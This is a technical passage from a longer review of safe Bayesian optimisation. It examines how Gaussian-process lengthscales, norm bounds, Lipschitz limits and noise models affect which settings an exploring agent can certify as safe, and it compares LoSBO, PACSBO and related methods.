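If the readings are equal, the first term is zero and the logarithm falls without limit as r approaches 1, so the fitted lengthscale goes to infinity. If the readings differ slightly, the first term keeps the fitted r just below 1. For the Gaussian kernel with prior variance 1, the fitted lengthscale is then roughly the distance between the two places divided by the difference between the readings.

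Suppose an agent estimates the lengthscale from readings at two places 0.5 apart. Readings of 2.0 and 2.1 give an estimate of about 5. Lowering the second reading by 0.09, to 2.01, raises the estimate to about 50. A single noise-free reading of 2 would then certify as safe everything within about 42 units, instead of about 4.

Karvonen and Oates call the problem ill-posed because two almost identical data sets can lead to predictions that barely overlap. They point out that near-constant data can occur in practice, for example when an optimiser samples a flat region of the function. A safe agent is particularly likely to collect such data because engineers often choose a flat region as its starting point.

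Several common remedies still give an infinite lengthscale. These include estimating the prior variance along with the lengthscale, letting the prior mean be an unknown combination of given functions that fits the data up to a constant, and replacing maximum likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each reading from all the others. Cross-validation doesn't help because, on constant data, a model with a very long lengthscale predicts every reading perfectly.

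Including noise in the model keeps the variance above zero and makes the problem well-posed, but the lengthscale can still be infinite. Karvonen and Oates found infinite lengthscales in numerical experiments when the assumed noise was large enough. In the two-reading example with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the lengthscale is infinite whenever the readings differ by less than about 0.14, because noise alone can explain the difference. Two readings of exactly 2 then give a standard deviation of 0.07 everywhere on the map, so the agent certifies the whole map.

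A prior distribution on the lengthscale can keep the estimate finite, but with so little information in the data, the estimate mostly reflects the prior. Choosing the prior is then much the same judgement as fixing the lengthscale in advance.

### Readings taken only where f is high

A safe agent measures mostly where f is high. Whether this makes its estimates too optimistic depends on how the agent chose where to measure.

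If the agent chose each place using only its earlier readings, the joint probability of the function, the places and the readings is

p(f) · ∏ p(xᵢ | earlier places and readings) · p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)).

The middle factors do not contain f, so they cancel when the agent calculates the posterior. If the model is correct, the estimates are the same as if someone had fixed the measurement locations in advance. The simple average of the readings is still higher than the average of f over the whole map, but the GP accounts for where the readings came from.

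The cancellation fails if someone used private knowledge of f to choose a place. Suppose an expert knows the values of f at two places, A and B, and tells the agent to start at the one with the higher value. The two values have a correlation of 0.5, and the agent starts at A and measures 0.5 without noise. The standard model gives a 39 per cent probability that the value at B is below the threshold of 0. But the expert chose A because its value is higher, so the value at B must be below 0.5, which raises the probability to 63 per cent.

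Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, define preferential sampling as any dependence between the function f and the choice of places to measure it, as when mineral prospectors drill where they expect rich ore. They simulated random functions on a unit square, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and took 100 noise-free readings of each. In the preferential design, the density of measured places rose about sevenfold for each unit increase in f. They then predicted f near the centre of the square with ordinary kriging, fitting the parameters by maximum likelihood.

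| Design | Average error of the prediction (95% interval) | Typical size of the error (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random places | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| Clustered, unrelated to f | −0.05 to 0.10 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Preferential | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.39 to 1.62 |

The clustered design placed the readings as in the preferential design but took the values from a second, independent function. The predictions were less precise but not biased on average. The bias in the preferential design therefore came from the link between the places and the values, not from the uneven coverage. In another simulation, based on pollution monitoring in Galicia, the link was weaker and the bias was only about 0.1.

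Diggle and colleagues attribute the bias to errors in the fitted parameters and say the standard formulas would be correct if the parameters were known. That does not follow from their model, because in it the choice of places carries information about f itself. In the expert example, the agent knows every parameter, and the standard formula is still wrong.

They also found that preferential sampling severely distorted the estimated correlation. Measured places tend to have similarly high values, so their readings differ less than values at arbitrary places do. However, *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that some simple estimates of the correlation converge to the correct values under the same kind of sampling model. In that model, the selection raises the expected values at both places in a pair by the same amount, so the increase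 cancels in the difference between them. Only the estimated overall level remains too high, and the user can correct it.

The two results probably differ because Lu and colleagues consider an area that grows without limit, whereas Diggle and colleagues took 100 readings in a small square, where most readings can cluster around a few peaks. Neither model includes a strict safety limit, since low values make a measurement less likely but never rule it out. The cancellation depends on exactly how the chance of a measurement changes with the value.

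A strict safety threshold can heavily bias a prior estimated from safe settings alone. Suppose an engineer has an archive of readings from widely separated settings, but only those that earlier operators knew to be safe. If f has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 0, the archived values have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. A GP with this mean and standard deviation as its prior gives a distant setting a 9 per cent risk of being unsafe, when the true risk is 50 per cent.

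If an agent keeps all its readings, including any unsafe ones, and chooses where to sample using only its own data, it can in principle ignore how it made those choices when fitting the kernel's parameters, because the selection factors cancel from the likelihood. The fit can still be poor if there are few readings, and it describes the correlation outside the safe region only if the same kernel applies there.

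### What checks inside the safe region can detect

The agent can test its model by hiding some readings from S and predicting them from the rest. In the example with a true lengthscale of 1 and an assumed one of 2, suppose the agent predicts each hidden reading from a single neighbour at distance 1. About 25 per cent of the predictions will miss by more than two of the model's standard deviations, compared with 4.6 per cent if the model were right. With 20 well-separated pairs of places, the agent would see about five such misses instead of one, enough to suspect the model.

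The test must involve the same kind of prediction as the task. If the hidden readings have neighbours at distance 0.1, only about 8 per cent of the predictions miss, and 20 pairs would hardly reveal the error. An agent that will have to extrapolate should therefore hide whole blocks of readings and predict each block from one side. If S is small compared with the lengthscale, there may be room for only one or two such tests.

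Noise-free data also let an agent check its assumed function space. Wenzel and colleagues explain that if f lies outside the kernel's RKHS, the norms of the fitted functions grow without limit as readings accumulate. An agent that sees this growth within S knows that its kernel is wrong.

Each new measurement the agent takes as it expands the safe region also tests the model, which predicts the reading and its uncertainty beforehand. If the model is right, the prediction errors divided by their predicted standard deviations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, even though the agent chose where to measure. A run of large errors is a reason to stop and revise the model. However, the agent must visit a place to run this test, and it visits only places the model has already classified as safe. Where safety drops abruptly, the first large error may therefore occur in an accident.

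No check inside S can confirm the correlation across its border. In the example with the factor c, readings from S have the same distribution whether c is 1 or 0, so any test based on them is equally likely to pass in either case, however many readings it uses. The same is true when a lengthscale changes only outside S and, for a fixed function, with the pairs described earlier that agree throughout S.

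Successful tests inside S support predictions outside it only if the two areas are alike in the relevant respects. For a rover, orbital images could show whether the same kind of terrain continues past the border. For an engine, physics might rule out a sudden change in pressure between two neighbouring settings.

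## Methods that assume less about the correlation

Physical knowledge can sometimes provide a limit on how steeply f changes, even when nobody knows how its values at different places are correlated. Fiedler and colleagues use such a limit in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which uses a GP to help choose where to measure but not to determine which places are safe. Other methods keep the GP's error bars and relax one of the conditions behind them, such as a known norm, kernel or noise. The methods differ in what they still assume, how they calculate the bound and how much certified area they lose.

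### A limit on steepness

LoSBO assumes that f is L-Lipschitz and that no measurement error is larger than E. If the agent reads y at some place, the value of f there is at least y − E, and over a distance d it can fall by at most L·d. So at distance d from the reading,

f(x) ≥ y − E − L·d.

The agent certifies every place where the right-hand side is at least h. With y = 2, E = 0.1, L = 1.5 and h = 0, the agent can use one reading to certify everything within a distance of 1.9/1.5 ≈ 1.27. The certified set is the seed set plus all the areas certified from readings so far.

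If L and E are correct, the agent never enters an unsafe place, so the guarantee has no failure probability. It also doesn't depend on a prior. A GP with a high prior mean can certify distant places as safe without evidence, but LoSBO's lower bound keeps falling with distance from the observations.

LoSBO chooses measurements as SafeOpt does, using the GP's intervals to find expanders and potential maximisers. A wrong lengthscale or a small β can make these choices inefficient but not unsafe. Users can therefore tune β freely and refit the kernel after every measurement, which would void SafeOpt's guarantee.

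The proof also works under weaker conditions. The noise limit may vary with place and time, and any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace L·d. The proof therefore covers some functions that have no Lipschitz constant. For example, with the exponential kernel and prior variance 1, the norm bound implies that f changes by at most B√(2(1 − exp(−d/ℓ))) over a distance d.

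Where f is only just above the threshold, noise can push a reading below it and trigger an emergency stop at a safe place. To prevent these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues suggest subtracting 2E instead of E. Every newly certified place then has a value of at least h + E, so no reading there can fall below h. In the example, this reduces the certified distance from 1.27 to 1.20.

LoSBO does not use the information in trends. In the earlier example with a second reading at −0.5, the Gaussian kernel's estimate depended on whether the values were rising or falling towards the border, but LoSBO certifies the same places beyond the border in both cases. It also assumes the steepest permitted fall everywhere, even where the readings have been level so far.

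For the Mars rover, this could prevent any exploration. On level ground, a step has a value of 0, which is 0.47 metres above the threshold. If a one-metre ledge may begin at the next square, the value can fall by one metre over one metre. With L = 1, the rover can certify less than half a metre of ground ahead as safe, so it never leaves its starting area.

### LoSBO compared with a proven multiplier

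Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with a proven multiplier computed from the determinant. Both algorithms received the same Lipschitz constant, 10 per cent above the steepest slope of the true function. Real-β-SafeOpt also received the correct norm of 10, while LoSBO used β = 2 to choose its measurements. The noise was at most 0.01, and LoSBO used E = 0.02 to avoid false alarms.

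With the correct Gaussian kernel, neither algorithm broke the safety limit in a million runs of 20 measurements each.

| | LoSBO | Real-β-SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that never started exploring | 0.018% | 30.40% |
| Final performance | 90.90% | 82.45% |

Much of the difference comes from the settings. After one reading, Real-β-SafeOpt multiplies the standard deviation at the measured point, about 0.1, by about 10.4, so its lower bound is about 1 below the estimate. LoSBO subtracts only 0.02 from the reading.

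LoSBO also performed better than Real-β-SafeOpt on functions generated with a Matérn 3/2 kernel, and its performance dropped less when the model's lengthscale was four times too long. It still performed better in the team's other tests with a wrong lengthscale or kernel.

These results show that separating safety from exploration helps when L is known almost exactly. Fiedler and colleagues did not test LoSBO with an L that was too small. In the example above, if the true constant were 3 instead of 1.5, f could be as low as −1.9 at the edge of the certified set. Each run also began in a safe interval that contained the maximum, so the agent never had to cross a gap.

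SafeOpt's proof that the agent explores everything it can reach does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, although they saw none in their tests. For instance, if the GP's intervals are too narrow, LoSBO could underestimate the function at some point and never measure there, even though a measurement would have enlarged the certified set.

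They also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a variant for higher-dimensional problems. Since LoSBO's certified set is a union of balls around the readings, the variant can search each ball with standard optimisation software instead of checking every point on a grid. On one-dimensional functions it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. They also tested it on functions with up to ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cautiously high L shrinks the balls drastically, because doubling L halves each ball's radius and divides its volume by 1,024.

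### Estimating the norm from a dense set of readings

The interpolant s is the function of smallest norm that passes through the noise-free readings, so its norm is never larger than that of f. The squared norms differ by ‖f − s‖², which the agent cannot calculate. Wenzel and colleagues prove that if f is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the norm of f − s falls at least as fast as a power of the fill distance as the readings become denser. Approximation theorists call this faster convergence superconvergence. The fill distance is the greatest distance from any place in the domain to its nearest reading.

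Their first algorithm fits a curve of the form c − c′aᵇ to the squared norms of successive interpolants, where a is the fill distance, and returns √c. Suppose the fill distance halves twice and the squared norms are 18, 19 and 19.5. The second increase is half the first, so the fitted curve approaches 20 and the estimate is √20 ≈ 4.47. The last interpolant alone would give √19.5 ≈ 4.42.

The second algorithm estimates an upper bound. It measures how much each interpolant differs from the next, fits a power law to these differences, and adds up the contributions that all finer grids would make.

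Wenzel's team tested both algorithms in 16 cases where they could calculate the true norm, with up to 513 readings on an interval. All the estimates were within 0.6 per cent of the true norm. The paper reports that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but in one case the printed estimate, 4.49873, is slightly below the true norm, 4.49880. This confirms that the result is an estimate and not a guaranteed upper bound. The theorem describes what happens as the readings become ever denser, but the algorithms apply it to a finite number of readings.

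In a test on the controller of a simulated chemical reactor, the first algorithm estimated a norm of about 46. The team then fitted a new interpolant to 50 random readings and used the estimated norm to compute its error bars. They found no violations of the error bars on a grid of 10,000 points.

The theory covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the Gaussian kernel. The method also needs a dense grid over the whole domain, which restricts it to a few dimensions. If measuring everywhere would be dangerous, an engineer with a good simulation could estimate the norm there and use that estimate for the real machine, assuming that the machine is no rougher than the simulation.

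### Estimating the norm while exploring

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during exploration. It generates many random functions that fit the agent's readings and differ elsewhere, and calculates their norms. It then sets B to at least the average norm plus a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 functions whose norms span a range of 10, and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, the margin is 0.51.

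The margin covers only the error from using finitely many random functions. The guarantee also assumes that the average norm of infinitely many such functions would be at least the norm of f.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* instead assumes that the norm of f is drawn independently from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The algorithm can then rank the random functions' norms and choose a high one. With 1,000 functions, roughly the 80th largest norm exceeds the norm of f with a probability of at least 90 per cent, at a confidence level of 99 per cent. A neural network can raise the chosen value as an extra precaution, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

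This assumption imposes a prior on f, as the paper acknowledges. In practice, the way the random functions are generated determines the prior. In the paper's experiments, each function on the full one-dimensional domain combines 500 kernel functions, with weights between −1 and 1 except for those needed to fit the readings. Before any readings, such a function typically has a norm of √(500/3), or about 13. Allowing weights between −2 and 2 would double this typical norm.

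In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. The true norms were between 1 and 10, below the recipe's typical value of 13. The readings came from random places across the whole domain, so the test did not measure how well an agent can estimate the norm from a safe region alone.

In tests of safe exploration, the complete algorithm found the maximum of a function of norm 5 without a violation. SafeOpt broke the safety limit with B = 1 and was too cautious with B = 25 to find the maximum in time. The complete algorithm also made no unsafe trials in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real Furuta pendulum.

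The paper further reduces caution by estimating separate norms for small cubes around the readings. The norm of the whole function can be much larger than the norm near the agent, because unsafe areas are often rougher. For example, suppose a controller setting a multiplies the system's deviation from its target at every step. With a = 0.9999 the deviation slowly shrinks toward zero, but with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit, so f can change sharply between two almost identical settings.

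The agent certifies its next places just outside the safe set, so it needs to know how f behaves there. This weakens the paper's argument that the norm outside the safe set is superfluous because the agent does not go there. A cube that crosses the border includes an area the agent has not measured, and the estimate for that area again comes from the random functions.

### Allowing for a wrong kernel

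Another approach keeps the kernel but allows f to differ from the model by a limited amount. Ilija Bogunovic and Andreas Krause studied this kind of misspecification in 2021. Suppose f = g + e, where g has a norm of at most B and the error e is never larger than ε. The GP's estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, so e affects both the true value at x and each reading. The error bar must therefore grow by

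ε(1 + Σ|wᵢ|).

The sum of the absolute weights is at most √n·σ(x)/τ, so the extra term can grow with the number of readings. The error e is the same each time a measurement is repeated, so averaging does not remove it.

The extra term is manageable when ε is small, but a cliff makes the term large. If the function suddenly drops by 2, any continuous g must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the drop, so ε must be at least 1. In the example with a single reading of 2 and β = 2, an ε that large would leave the agent unable to certify even the place where it took the reading.

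Fiedler and colleagues caution that algorithms designed for this setting might sample unsafe places, because they are built to find a high value of f efficiently. That search also has weaker guarantees in this setting. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* that the worst-case bound on the total shortfall from the maximum then contains an unavoidable term proportional to the number of measurements.

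If the kernel's form is known but its parameters are not, the agent can certify only places that are safe under every plausible parameter value. In 2022, Alexandre Capone, Armin Lederer and Sandra Hirche proposed error bounds for unknown kernel parameters. The shortest lengthscale in the range determines which places the agent can certify from a single reading, but a longer one can be stricter when there are several readings, because it extends a falling trend further.

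For a fixed function and a Gaussian kernel, the agent can cover a range of lengthscales by using the shortest one with a larger norm bound. Each function in the RKHS for the longest lengthscale also belongs to the RKHS for the shortest. In D dimensions, its norm in the second space is at most (ℓ_max/ℓ_min)^(D/2) times its norm in the first. For lengthscales from 0.5 to 2, this factor is 2 in one dimension and 64 in six.

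In 2019, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues published an algorithm that needs no such range in advance. It gradually shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm bound until the function space contains f. But as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out, the algorithm gives no safety guarantee and does not indicate when the space is large enough. Until then, the error bars may be too narrow.

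A range of parameters also helps only if it includes the lengthscale that applies outside S, which readings from S cannot reveal.

### Learning the kernel from other tasks

Measurements of similar machines or terrains can provide evidence about places the agent has not visited. In 2022, Jonas Rothfuss and colleagues proposed learning the GP's prior from these related tasks. Unlike the transfer methods for crossing a gap, this approach uses the other tasks to learn how f typically varies, without assuming that their safe areas lie in the same places.

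In a simple version, engineers have measured n earlier machines completely. For each one, they compute error bars from readings at the same safe settings, then find the smallest multiplier β that would have made those error bars correct everywhere. They use the largest of these n values for the next machine.

If the new machine is as likely as any of the n earlier machines to need the largest multiplier, its error bars fail with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Limiting that probability to 5 per cent requires 19 earlier machines, and 1 per cent requires 99. The argument doesn't need a norm bound or a correct kernel, but it assumes that the new machine is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and that somebody could safely measure the earlier ones outside the region where the new machine must stay.

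Yu and colleagues use a language model to write the GP's mean function and kernel from documents about the task. Their software checks, for example, that the kernel matrix is valid, but many valid kernels describe the wrong correlation. They judge the method by how quickly it finds high values of f, not by whether it avoids unsafe values.

### Unknown noise

LoSBO requires a limit on every measurement error, and the usual GP bound requires a sub-Gaussian scale ρ. Some sensors, such as radar, may meet neither requirement because they can occasionally produce very large errors. The noise may also depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that a computer can draw samples from the noise distribution.

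Before each update, their algorithm draws a set of simulated errors, called scenarios, and takes the largest as the limit for the latest reading. With the paper's settings and a single function, this takes 71 draws for the first reading and 158 for the hundredth. The goal is that each limit fails with a probability of at most 10 per cent, except in 0.1 per cent of cases. The multiplier is then

β = B + (q/τ)·√(Σ ε̄ᵢ²),

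where ε̄ᵢ is the limit for reading i and q is a number slightly below 1 that depends on the measured places.

This formula works for any noise a computer can simulate, but it treats every error as if it were close to its limit. For 100 readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, B = 2 and τ = 0.1, β is about 30. The general formula gave 7.4 for similar settings because it accounts for independent errors partly cancelling.

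The proof also appears to have a gap. It requires the limits to cover the combined noise of all the readings, but the theorem behind it only controls the failure probability of each limit separately. If each of 20 limits has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as 12 per cent. When at least one limit fails, the error bars may still be correct in most cases, since typical errors are far smaller than their limits.

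In one experiment, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting x. The new algorithm stayed safe and the ordinary method did not, but the ordinary method was given a noise scale of 0.00001, when the true scale at x = 0.5 was 0.1. The experiment therefore confirms that badly underestimating the noise is dangerous, but not that the new method is better than a cautious choice of ρ. In a simulated robot task with Gaussian noise, the new algorithm made no unsafe trials in 200 iterations.

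The method still needs a norm bound, since the multiplier includes B. Tokmak and colleagues also do not prove that the algorithm finishes in finite time for every kind of noise, because β may grow too fast.

### What the agent still has to assume

The table shows the results of several of these methods for the single reading of 2 at x = 0, with a threshold of 0. Unless stated otherwise, the kernel is Gaussian with ℓ = 1 and the noise level is 0.1.

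| Method | What it still assumes | How it calculates the bound | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | f is a draw from this GP | β = 2 | 0.82 |
| Known misspecification | f differs from such a draw by at most 0.1 | β = 2 plus the extra term | 0.75 |
| Known misspecification | f differs from such a draw by at most 0.5 | β = 2 plus the extra term | 0.44 |
| Range of lengthscales | f is a draw from a GP with ℓ between 0.5 and 2 | β = 2 with the strictest lengthscale | 0.41 |
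| Proven multiplier | The norm is at most 3 | General formula, β = 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Sampled noise | The norm is at most 3 and the noise is Gaussian | Largest of 71 simulated errors | about 0.33 |
| LoSBO | L = 3 and no error exceeds 0.1 | Straight line from the reading | 0.63 |
| LoSBO | L = 1.5 and no error exceeds 0.1 | Straight line from the reading | 1.27 |

A norm of at most 3 implies L = 3 here, so LoSBO needs a weaker assumption about f than the norm bound. It still reaches further than the proven multiplier because that multiplier is loose. With a noise-free reading, the sharpest possible bound from the norm would reach 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the Lipschitz rule. A GP can also narrow the gap as readings accumulate, because it averages out noise and uses trends.

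A common objection is that these methods replace one untestable assumption with another. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* raises this objection to LoSBO because L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues themselves reject estimating L from measurements during safe exploration, because those measurements would already have to be safe. The objection applies equally to the random functions, the misspecification level ε and the similarity between tasks.

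Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reply that engineers can rarely derive a norm bound but can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. They add that practitioners have to judge the assumptions case by case.

For example, suppose a heater must stay below 60 °C, and engineers know that it loses at least 5 more watts for every degree it warms. Each extra watt then raises its steady temperature by at most 0.2 degrees. If a sensor accurate to within 1 degree reads 40 °C at 100 watts, the agent may increase the power by up to (60 − 40 − 1)/0.2 = 95 watts. The engineers do not need a kernel, and they can check the heat loss separately. The calculation fails if a cooling fan stops and the heater loses less heat than they assumed.

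If the engineers do not fully trust either assumption, the agent can certify a place only when it passes both the GP test and the Lipschitz test. The agent then stays safe as long as either the GP's error bars or the limits L and E are correct. In the example with L = 1.5, adding the Lipschitz test does not shrink the certified set if the GP uses ℓ = 1, because the GP test already stops at 0.82. If the GP wrongly uses ℓ = 2, the GP test alone would certify places up to 1.65, but the Lipschitz test stops the agent at 1.27.
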